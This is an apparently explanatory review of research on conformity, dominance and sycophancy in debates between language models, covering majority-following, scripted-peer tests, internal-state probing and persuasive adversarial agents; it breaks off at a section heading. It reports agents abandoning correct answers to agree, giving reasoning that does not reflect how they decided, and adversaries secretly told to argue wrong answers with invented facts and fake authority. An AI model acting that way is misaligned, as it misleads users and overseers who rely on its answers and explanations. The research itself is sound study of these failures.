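# Dominance and conformity in debates between language models, and how facilitation and training address them

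## How language models debate, and what conformity and dominance mean

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, over one or more rounds. Researchers call each model an agent, and the models in one debate are a panel. Researchers have tried debate on arithmetic, exam questions, medical consultations and marking other models' work, hoping that a group will catch mistakes that a single model would miss.

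The panel usually ends in agreement, but it is less clear how strongly that agreement supports the answer. Agreement among three agents is some reason to believe an answer if they reached it separately, but agents that have read each other's messages may only be repeating the answer that two of them gave at the start, or the answer of whichever agent wrote the longest and most confident message.

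### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), a group at MIT and Google Brain, set out the version that many later experiments copy, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs like this:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The software that runs the debate pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
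3. Each agent writes a new response, in which it keeps its answer or changes it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and then a majority vote over the latest answers decides.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the debate step as

$g_i^t \sim l_i(P(q, o_i^t, g_i^{t-1}))$

Here $g_i^t$ is the response of agent $i$ in round $t$, $l_i$ is its language model, $P$ is the debate prompt and $q$ is the question. The agent's own response from the previous round is $g_i^{t-1}$, and $o_i^t$ is the only input that contains the other agents' responses from that round.

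*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found three common ways of reaching a decision: a majority vote, a judge (another model that reads the debate and picks an answer), or consensus, where the debate runs until no agent disagrees. A panel is homogeneous if all its agents are copies of one model and heterogeneous otherwise. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorted 151 debate designs from 141 studies. In 72% of the designs, every agent receives every other agent's messages, and in 86% the messages arrive word for word rather than as summaries. Agents speak simultaneously in 47% and take turns in 42%. When they take turns, an early speaker can anchor the rest. Motger and colleagues think the field settled on its usual design by convention, since few studies compare it with alternatives.

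*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, where competing arguments help a judge assess answers it could not check unaided, from debate for producing answers, where the debaters revise their own. Questions about conformity and dominance arise mainly in the second kind, because the debaters are supposed to change their answers.

Du and colleagues hoped that the agents would correct one another. They compared this to a student who solves an exam problem in two ways and rechecks both when the results differ. When three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a 2023 model, debated for two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose to 82%, from 67% for a single agent. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the panel still finished with the right one, so the discussion sometimes did more than spread an answer that one agent already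 had. But they also found that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that some debates ended with every agent confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

### One round, worked through

One of Du and colleagues' example problems describes a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. In a hypothetical panel, agent A gets 595, while B and C both double the diamonds instead of the rubies and get 665.

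Each agent reads the other two and answers again. A change of an agent's answer from one round to the next is a flip. It is harmful if it goes from right to wrong and helpful if it goes from wrong to right. Here are two ways the round could go:

| | A | B | C | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 595 | 665 | 665 | – | – | 665 (wrong) |
| A gives way | 665 | 665 | 665 | 1 | 0 | 665 (wrong) |
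| A persuades B and C | 595 | 595 | 595 | 0 | 2 | 595 (right) |

Both rounds end in unanimity, so the degree of agreement doesn't distinguish them. Group accuracy helps only partly. When A gives way, the vote is wrong both before and after, so a study that reported only the panel's score would miss that the panel had lost its only correct answer. The agents answer simultaneously, so A could also switch to 665 in the same round that B and C switch to 595. B could also move from 665 to another wrong number, which is a flip but neither harmful nor helpful.

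Debate is worthwhile only if it produces what the last row of the table describes. A plain vote already gives the right answer when most agents start out right, so discussion can improve on it only by overturning a wrong majority or breaking a tie. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that as logic games grew harder, switches from a wrong majority to the right answer made up a growing share of debate's success.

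### The terms

Conformity is changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of the reasons they give. A conforms if it switches to 665 because two of the three agents chose it, but not if it switches because B's working looks sound, even though that working is wrong.

Conformity in this sense is not always a mistake. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that each agent is right 70% of the time, and that the agents err independently. The chance that A is wrong while B and C are right is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147, and the chance of the reverse is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. So when B and C both disagree with A, there is a 70% chance that they are right, even before A reads anyone's reasoning. But if B and C always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might, their two votes carry no more information than one, and the odds drop to even.

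Dominance means that one agent influences the others' answers far more than any other agent does. When A persuades B and C, A has all the influence in that round, which is good in this example. *When Order Matters* (2026) measures influence between a strong side and a weak side by how often each side's answer wins. It counts only the questions on which the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the debate adopted one of those answers, so the two shares add up to 100%. For a whole panel, an influence asymmetry score runs from 0, where influence is evenly spread, to 1, where one agent has all of it. The extreme case, which *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) takes from experiments with scripted agents, is an agent that never changes what it says, regardless of what it hears.

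Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user or another agent that reduces accuracy. The word first described chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extended it to debates, where a sycophantic debater drops a right answer to agree with a wrong one and a sycophantic judge repeats whichever response has the most polished or confident phrasing. Sycophancy overlaps with conformity, but an agent that conforms to a correct majority is not sycophantic, because it loses no accuracy.

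Overconfidence is stating a higher probability of being right than one's record supports, and calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. An agent that claims 90% confidence on each of a hundred questions is well calibrated if it gets ninety right and overconfident if it gets sixty right. Du and colleagues saw something like overconfidence in 2023 when they asked agents how sure they were of a fact. The agents reported high confidence even where copies of the same model disagreed about it.

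### Telling pressure from argument

The table shows that A moved from 595 to 665, but not why. A may have switched because it was outnumbered two to one, or because it followed B's reasoning and missed the slip. It may also have made the slip itself when it reworked the sum, in which case it would have changed its answer even without peers. The cause of a helpful flip is also unclear from the table, since B could find its own error on rereading the question, without A's influence.

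A's written explanation doesn't settle the matter either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' arguments, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, this early answer already matched the final one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered without peers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Llama. Much of a debater's written reasoning therefore seems to come after it has chosen its answer, so a statement like "I checked agent B's working and it is correct" is poor evidence that the agent checked anything. The early choice isn't necessarily conformity, because the agent had already read its peers' arguments and could have been persuaded by them. All three models are small, and the percentages may not carry over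 to the largest ones.

Researchers therefore need comparison conditions, and they rely mainly on two. The first, the majority-vote baseline, is the accuracy obtained by counting the agents' first answers. It is needed because several attempts beat one even without discussion. Wynn and colleagues found that debate lowered the accuracy of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of grade-school maths problems by about three points, from 87.6% for a vote over their first answers to 84.2% after debating. Compared with a single copy, which solved 76.4%, the debate would have appeared to raise accuracy by nearly eight points.

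The baseline helps evaluate the group's result, but it doesn't show why any one agent changed its answer. To study that, researchers use a reflection control, in which an agent reconsiders its answer without seeing its peers' responses. In the notation above, the researcher removes $o_i^t$ from the prompt and changes nothing else. Batra and colleagues also match the number of rounds, so that debating agents don't get more chances to reconsider than reflecting agents.

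Language models change many of their answers when asked to reconsider, even without seeing their peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam set, and looked at the questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked again without seeing their peers' answers, the copies changed 37% of their answers. The figure was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model needs its own control run. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally instructed to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. A debate prompt that encourages revision therefore needs a control prompt that encourages it equally, or the effect of the wording will be mistaken for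 peer influence.

Hao and colleagues add one condition in which agents see only their peers' answers, and another in which they also see the reasons. If an agent keeps its answer when it reflects alone but switches to a peer's when it sees only the answers, that is about as clear a case of conformity as an experiment can produce. Even then, the agent may be treating the number of votes as evidence, as in the calculation above, rather than yielding to pressure.

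In 2023, Du and colleagues compared debate with both a single agent that reflected on its answer and a vote among three agents. On arithmetic, the single agent scored 72%, the vote 69%, and debate 82%. On grade-school maths, the vote scored 81% and debate 85%, but each score had an error margin of nearly four points, so that result is much less secure. The arithmetic comparison also lacked a condition in which three agents each reflect and then vote, so it couldn't separate the effect of agents seeing each other's answers from the combined effect of reflection and voting.

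### Asch's line experiments

Many tests of conformity in language models are based on experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. He seated one real participant among six to eight confederates, who posed as participants and followed his instructions. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. People who did this task alone made mistakes on fewer than one trial in a hundred. In the group, the confederates all named the same wrong line on most trials before the participant answered.

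Participants then gave wrong answers on about a third of those trials. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put Asch's figure at 36.8% for 123 participants, and got 33% in their own replication in Bern. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 replications that averaged 25%. Most answers were therefore correct, which retellings of the experiment tend to leave out. Like A's flip, the wrong answers had more than one cause. In interviews, some of those who yielded said that they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out, while others had come to think that the group must be right.

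Versions of Asch's experiment for language models replace the confederates with scripted peers that all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants were almost never wrong when alone, so he could attribute nearly every error to the group. Researchers can't assume this with language models, because GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers on contested exam questions with no group present.

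### What researchers disagree about

The oldest dispute is over why debaters converge. One account is that agents give in to the majority, and another is that a single forceful agent persuades the rest. A third view is that social influence explains less than it seems to, because agents change their answers even without it and because, as *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues, voting accounts for most of debate's gain. Debaters also do not always converge. Qian ran debates on 50 opinion questions with recent models, including the GPT-5.6 family, and found that agents ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons, however much agreement or disagreement they expressed in the debate.

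Researchers also disagree about whether more reliable agents have more influence. If confident agents are usually right, a panel benefits from letting them dominate, and suppressing them would discard good information. But if confidence does not predict accuracy, the panel is following whoever sounds surest. Measuring influence alone does not settle this. *Who Is the Influencer?*, for example, deliberately studies influence on questions with no correct answer, so it does not show which model would have the most influence on questions that have one.

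Facilitation is any change to the conversation, rather than to the debaters' weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), that is meant to improve how the group decides. Examples include a moderator, a rule about who hears whom, and an outside viewpoint, meaning a position, argument or piece of evidence that no current member of the panel has put forward. The alternative is to train the debaters to keep a right answer when others disagree and to give up a wrong one for a good reason. Du and colleagues found that one form of facilitation, using prompts that made agents more stubborn, led to longer debates and better final answers. They also suspected that the agents were agreeable because they had been trained to follow instructions and please human raters. If so, a prompt may work against a tendency that only further training can remove.

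## The case that agents give way to the majority

The simplest explanation for agreement in a debate is that agents adopt the majority's answer. On this account, agent A in the treasure-chest example gives up its right answer because two agents disagree with it, and it would switch just as readily if B and C had given their answer without any working.

Researchers can test that last claim directly by showing an agent several identical wrong answers with no reasoning attached. Any influence on the agent must then come from the answers themselves and the peers who gave them, rather than from an argument.

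### Unanimous wrong answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, ran this test on small models from four families: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. They first asked the model each factual question alone and kept only the questions it got right. Then they wrote a dialogue in which one to nine participants all gave the same wrong answer before the model spoke. As the number of participants grew, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B kept its own answer less often and took the peers' answer more often. The same happened on two sets of opinion questions.

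When each participant gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, adding participants hardly changed Llama's accuracy on exam questions. The dialogue format and the mere presence of wrong answers therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy when participants agree on the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues also found that the two models that conformed most, Gemma2 and Llama-3, conformed less when one added participant dissented with a different wrong answer.

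The models also conformed more to "I think it is Kings" than to the bare word "Kings", and more still to confident phrasing. Across 57 exam subjects, Llama tended to conform more where its accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.777), and all the models conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low. Base versions conformed more than instruction-tuned ones, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the tendency.

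Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested larger models and added a history between the agent and its peers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, six scripted peers who answer before the agent does, and five protocols:

- **Raw:** the agent answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
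- **Trust:** the peers give right answers in earlier rounds and a wrong one in the last.
- **Doubt:** the peers give wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right one in the last.

Nobody tells the agent which of the earlier answers were right, so it has to judge the peers' record for itself. For the three misleading protocols, the conformity rate is

$CR^P = |Q^P_{wrong} \cap Q^R_{right}| \, / \, |Q^R_{right}|$

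where $Q^R_{right}$ is the set of questions that the agent answers correctly alone and $Q^P_{wrong}$ is the set that it gets wrong under protocol $P$. An agent that solves 200 questions alone and then misses 50 of those with six wrong peers has a conformity rate of 25%. The independence rate is the share of the same 200 questions that the agent also gets right under both Trust and Doubt.

| Conformity rate | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
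|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The first two columns support the majority account. GPT-4o gave up about a quarter of its right answers when six peers with no earlier history disagreed with it, and well over a third when the six had a good record. A longer record also increased conformity in Llama3-70B, whose rate under Trust rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

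The high rates in the Doubt column look like distrust, although Weng and colleagues count them as conformity. In that protocol, the peers end up with the right answer, which the agent also gives when alone, so an agent that gets the question wrong has moved away from the group. The conformity rate also includes every right answer that turned wrong for any reason, such as a switch to an option nobody proposed or a change the agent would have made if simply asked again.

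Larger models resisted the majority better, up to a point. From Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-72B, the conformity rate under Wrong Guidance fell from 95.3% to 28.9%, and the independence rate rose from 19.6% to 57.6%. But Llama3.1-405B did no better than Llama3.1-70B, which had a conformity rate of 9.2% under Wrong Guidance.

### Whether it matters who the peers are

An agent that defers to six peers may simply be reasoning well, since it isn't told that they are scripted to be wrong. On the assumptions of the earlier three-agent calculation, the odds favor six agents over one dissenter by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1.

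Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They gave each of 12 open-weight models seven peers who all chose the same wrong answer, on nine tasks ranging from a text version of Asch's lines to logic puzzles, and varied only a label. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers blue or green, without explaining the colours. A colour is not evidence of accuracy, so an agent that was only weighing evidence would treat both groups alike.

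The models dropped their own answer for the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no labels, 16.4% when they were labeled blue, and 4.2% when they were labeled green. Other labels showed the same pattern. The rate was 17.4% for peers labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% for peers labeled as humans. It was 16.4% for peers described as members of the model's own family and 6.9% for peers described as GPT models.

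This is good evidence that these models respond to something besides the number of votes, but most of the effect is resistance to outsiders. Being in the same group added only three or four points, and for model families even that rise could be chance. People react more strongly in both directions. Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that conformity rose from 32% to 58% with peers from the participant's own group and fell to 8% with outsiders.

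Soffer and colleagues also added an eighth peer who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no difference to the language models, while an ally from the opposite group strengthened the majority's existing effect. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding an outsider who gave the right answer raised conformity to 21.4%.

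That result is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a dissenter reduced conformity even when wrong. Soffer and colleagues mention other studies of allies without group labels, whose results also conflict. Correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. The safest reading is that one dissenter doesn't reliably reduce a language model's conformity the way it does a person's.

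The 13.3% baseline is modest, and only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, exceeded 16.9%, with a rate of 40.8%. The models in these tests also answered immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the baseline halved to 6.7% and the group labels lost most of their effect. Debaters normally write out their reasoning, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a debate.

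### Debates with real peers

Wynn and colleagues let agents debate freely and show one another their reasons. They formed ten panels from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ran two rounds of debate on three question sets, and compared the final vote with a vote over the first answers. Accuracy was lower after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on a set of common-sense questions. Some of these drops are large enough to distinguish from noise, but many are too small.

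Panels lost accuracy even when stronger models held the majority. Mistral-7B was by far the weakest of the three models, and a panel of two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one of Mistral lost 8.0 points on common-sense questions, 8.2 on exam questions and 6.8 on grade-school maths. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in place of Llama, the losses were smaller, at 2.2, 2.0 and 0.4 points. Across the experiments, agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

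Wynn and colleagues then counted how many peers had agreed with an agent before each time it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, and less likely with each additional supporter. This pattern would appear if agents follow the majority, but also if they stand alone mainly on hard questions, where they are unsure of their answers to begin with. The counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

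Another experiment was designed to remove the motive for agreeing. The prompt promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise the total. This did not reliably reduce harmful flips, and in many settings they became more common. The instruction should have helped if the agents still favoured their own answers and were agreeing out of something like politeness. Perhaps a sentence in a prompt is too weak to override a habit learned in training, or perhaps the agents were already trying to be right and took their peers' answers as good evidence.

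It's hard to tell from such debates how much agreement is too much, so Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared agents with human groups. The human groups came from 100 recorded online discussions of the Wason card task, in which people see four cards and a rule and must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. Most people get it wrong at first. Shao replaced every participant with an agent, told each agent the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion, and let the agents talk. The agents ran on deepseek-v4-flash, released in 2026, in both a chat mode and a reasoning mode.

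About a fifth of the human participants never posted, which makes human consensus look rarer than it was. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a different correction for silent participants, using 98 of the groups, gave nearly identical gaps.

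Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle to check whether the model was recalling the famous puzzle. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

A control run with the peers' messages hidden shows how much of this agreement came from the agents reading one another. In chat mode, 87.0% of groups ended with identical answers when members could read one another's messages, but only 31.0% did when they couldn't. In reasoning mode the figures were 100% and 91.0%, so those agents would have agreed almost every time without any discussion, probably because copies of one model solve the puzzle in the same way. The chat results therefore fit the majority account, but the near-unanimity of the reasoning groups is little evidence for or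 against it. Even in chat mode, the agents were defending answers that Shao had assigned to them, and they may have given those up more easily than answers they had worked out themselves.

### The majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies majority-following in a choice between two arbitrary options, neither of which is better. *Science Advances* published the paper in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent starts with one of the options, chosen at random. The software then picks agents one at a time, shows each one every other agent's current choice and asks it to choose again. According to ScienceAlert, the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, receive no reward for agreeing and are not instructed to follow the majority.

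Let $m$ be the size of the majority, measured as the number of agents that hold the first option minus the number that hold the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone holds the first option. The probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}[1 + \tanh(\beta m)]$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. At β = 0 the agent flips a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the larger side. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours.

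Suppose β is 1.5 and the group is split 60 to 40, so that $m$ = 0.2. Then βm = 0.3, tanh(0.3) is about 0.29, and the next agent picks the majority option with a probability of about 65%. That is more than the 60% who already hold it, so the majority tends to grow. At 65 to 35 the probability rises to about 71%, and the split levels off at around 93 to 7. A majority can last only if β is greater than 1. With β = 0.8, for example, the same 60/40 split gives a probability of only 58%, and the majority shrinks back towards an even split.

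A group needs a stronger force than that to become unanimous. The threshold is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The equation fitted every model in their main comparison except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

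This is the clearest demonstration that language models follow majorities without being persuaded, because no option is better than another. The peers are also live agents that can change their choices, whereas Zhu and colleagues' peers followed a script. But an agent loses nothing by joining the majority when the options are equivalent, and one that treats agreement as mildly useful would behave the same way. The results come from models from 2024 or earlier and groups of ten or more, so they don't give a value of β for a three-agent panel working on a maths problem.

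The finding that more capable models have a stronger majority force appears to conflict with BenchForm, where larger models were often more independent, but both results can hold if an agent weighs the majority against what it knows. A capable model that knows the answer could then use that knowledge to resist six wrong peers, but it would have no such knowledge to use when the choice is arbitrary. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints in which the group went beyond arbitrary choices and found that following the majority also led models to wrong answers and unsafe values.

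### What agents represent when they give in

The evidence above concerns only what agents write. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models to see whether an agent that states the majority's answer still holds information pointing to its own answer.

Ni and Zou used questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The first step gives Spain, the bridge, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The second gives Madrid. The agent first answers alone, and the test continues only if its answer is right. Three scripted peers then all give a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. Just as it begins this second answer, Ni and Zou read its internal state with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses the state at an intermediate layer of the model to estimate which words the model is on the way to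 producing.

The score is the rate at which the bridge appears among the top 100 candidates, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, minus the same rate for an unrelated control. A score of 0 means the bridge appeared no more often than the control. Ni and Zou chose the layers and hypotheses using separate questions and registered them before running the main tests. The table gives the share of agents that adopted the peers' answer and the average bridge score among those that did. In the "hidden" runs, Ni and Zou replaced the text of the agent's first answer with a note that the agent had submitted one.

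| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When agents could see their first answer, those from three models still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. Llama agents barely represented it unless their first answer was hidden. The bridge also appeared in agents that had not answered before hearing their peers, so a model can work it out from the question, rather than carry it over from a first answer, and still write something else.

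Hiding an agent's earlier answer had a surprisingly large effect. Qwen3.5-4B went from being one of the models least likely to give in in this literature to giving in nine times out of ten. Each agent sees its previous response in the standard debate procedure, so the "visible" column applies there. But a designer who trims the conversation history to save space could unintentionally change how readily the agents conform.

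Whether this amounts to public agreement and private dissent depends on the model. Ni and Zou pushed the internal states of agents that gave way towards the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, a gap that chance might explain, and in Gemma and Llama the push had no effect. The signal is also faint, since the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others if the bridge has to appear among the top 10 candidates instead of the top 100.

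Ni and Zou caution that a represented premise is not a belief. A model might compute "Spain" automatically on reading "Sagrada Familia", regardless of which city it now accepts as the capital. Agents almost never gave in on the capital-city questions, and the results come mostly from questions about people's birthplaces and universities. If agents consistently retained the right answer internally when they gave in, a vote over the answers that the J-lens ranked highest should beat a vote over what the agents said. In free debates among copies of each model, it didn't in the first round for any of the four models.

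### Scripted peers and missing reasons

The main objection to this work is that most of the tests script the peers' answers and leave out their reasons. Zhu, Weng, Soffer and their colleagues all did this, as did Ni and Zou in their main experiment. In a real debate, an agent faces a united wrong majority only when its peers make the same mistake, and it can usually read their reasoning.

Agents gave way much less often in Ni and Zou's free debates than with scripted peers. Three copies of each model discussed up to 200 facts that the model knew. In the first round, only 29 Llama agents switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one, and in the other three models the counts were 6, 3 and 2. With scripted peers, a quarter of Gemma's agents and 90% of Llama's gave in. The scripted tests measure how an agent responds to a wrong majority, but not how often it will meet one. Agents seem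 to meet one rarely on questions that the model knows well. The 29 Llama agents still represented the bridge, with a score of 0.20, so the internal finding doesn't depend entirely on the script.

The missing reasons are harder to deal with. Seeing B's working might help A spot the slip, or a fluent explanation might make the wrong answer more convincing. Wynn and colleagues' agents exchanged reasons and still made harmful flips, so those flips didn't happen because agents saw only bare answers. But the votes may not have caused them either, since agents also change their answers in response to arguments or, as in Hao and colleagues' control runs, after simply reconsidering.

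Agents' joining the majority also does not easily explain the falls in accuracy that Wynn and colleagues report. If agents only ever joined the larger side, a three-agent panel would keep the majority answer it started with, so, ties aside, a vote that was right before the debate would still be right after it. When the panels did worse than a vote over their first answers, at least one agent must have left a correct majority. Either a peer in the minority persuaded that agent, or the agent would have changed its answer anyway.

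## The case that one forceful agent can carry the group

The second account of convergence holds that the way an agent argues can matter more than how many agents hold each answer, so one forceful debater's answer can become the panel's. It builds on cases in which an agent in the minority talks others out of a correct majority answer, as may have happened in Wynn and colleagues' debates.

An agent may sway a debate by writing more than its peers, claiming expertise, or arguing more skilfully because it is a more capable model. Its message may also sit in a favourable place in the other agents' prompts. It can also state its confidence as a number, which may or may not be reliable. Researchers have varied length, rhetoric, ability and position, and found effects ranging from none to more than 20 points of accuracy.

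### One decider and five peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these in one setup. A "representative" agent, standing in for an assistant that consults other agents before answering its user, reads a question and five peers' answers with reasons, then picks an option. Honest peers answer the question. Adversaries have secret instructions to defend one particular wrong option as persuasively as they can, using invented facts or fake authority if that helps. The software shuffles the five messages so that no peer benefits from its position.

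The questions come from MMLU-Pro, MetaTool (a test of tool use), and BBQ (a test of social bias). Each BBQ question follows a short story about two people. The story contains the answer in the "disambiguated" version but not in the ambiguous one, where the correct response is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell.

This is how accuracy fell on the disambiguated questions about gender as adversaries replaced honest peers, with each peer giving a one-sentence reason:

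| Adversaries among the five peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 95.0% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 66.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | 38.8% |

The newest model, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, also became less accurate with more adversaries. On disambiguated questions about race, its accuracy fell from 99.5% with no adversaries to 88.4% with three and 71.7% with five, a smaller drop than GPT-4o's. On ambiguous questions about race, its accuracy fell from 99.0% with no adversaries to 66.8% with three, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o, and to 27.8% with five.

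Most of the damage comes from the number of adversaries, as the majority account predicts. A lone adversary that offered only one sentence lowered GPT-4o's score by half a point. If the rival account is right and one forceful agent can carry the group, that lone adversary should do more harm when it argues more forcefully.

### Longer messages

Ko and colleagues had a single adversary write one, three or five sentences, or one or three paragraphs, and ran this test only on the two Qwen models. The table compares the points of accuracy lost when this adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence with the points lost when a second one-sentence adversary joined the first.

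| Disambiguated BBQ questions | Three paragraphs instead of one sentence | A second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, race | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, gender | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, race | 10.2 | 18.1 |

Ko and colleagues conclude that one agent's verbosity can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries. That is true of the 7B model on these questions. For the 14B model, the extra length lowered the score a little over half as much as adding a second adversary did, though the drop was much larger in absolute terms than the 7B model's. Length mattered less on other questions. It lowered either model's score by less than three points on exam and tool-use questions, and had almost no effect on the 14B model's score on ambiguous BBQ questions.

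In one example, a man and a woman come to a domestic violence crisis centre. The man has just started getting counselling, and the woman is an experienced therapist who was able to help. When asked who provides counselling to survivors, several honest peers briefly answered that the woman does. One adversary wrote five sentences claiming that the story didn't give enough information. The representative sided with the adversary, and its explanation repeated the adversary's wording. Ko and colleagues asked the representative for its reasons in this example but not in the main runs. Batra and colleagues' early-answer test showed that an agent's account of its own decision is weak evidence of how it decided, but the representative's answer was still wrong.

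These numbers are hard to apply to an ordinary debate for two reasons. Three paragraphs contain more claims than one sentence, so the representative may have responded to the extra arguments rather than the extra words. Having the adversary pad a single argument with filler would have separated the two effects. The difference in length was also extreme. On the gender questions, the 14B adversary's messages grew from about 53 words to about 254, while the honest peers still wrote one sentence each. Debaters normally all write out their reasoning, so it is harder for one of them to stand out.

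### Rhetoric

In another test, the adversaries presented themselves as credible experts, supported their claims with data and logical structure, or appealed to emotion. Qwen2.5-7B was no more likely to answer incorrectly than with neutral adversaries, and it did slightly better on some BBQ questions. Qwen2.5-14B was more susceptible. Claims of expertise and a logical style each lowered its accuracy across the exam subjects, and all three styles lowered it on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to seven points. They had no effect when the story contained the answer.

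The styles changed the messages' length by only about five words, so length doesn't explain their effect. The reported comparison used three adversaries out of five, already a majority, so it isn't clean evidence about a single forceful speaker. Ko and colleagues also didn't give any peer a title or rank. The tests of apparent standing used a self-declared expert and a more capable model, and a debater introduced as "the senior physician" might influence the group more than either.

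### More capable peers
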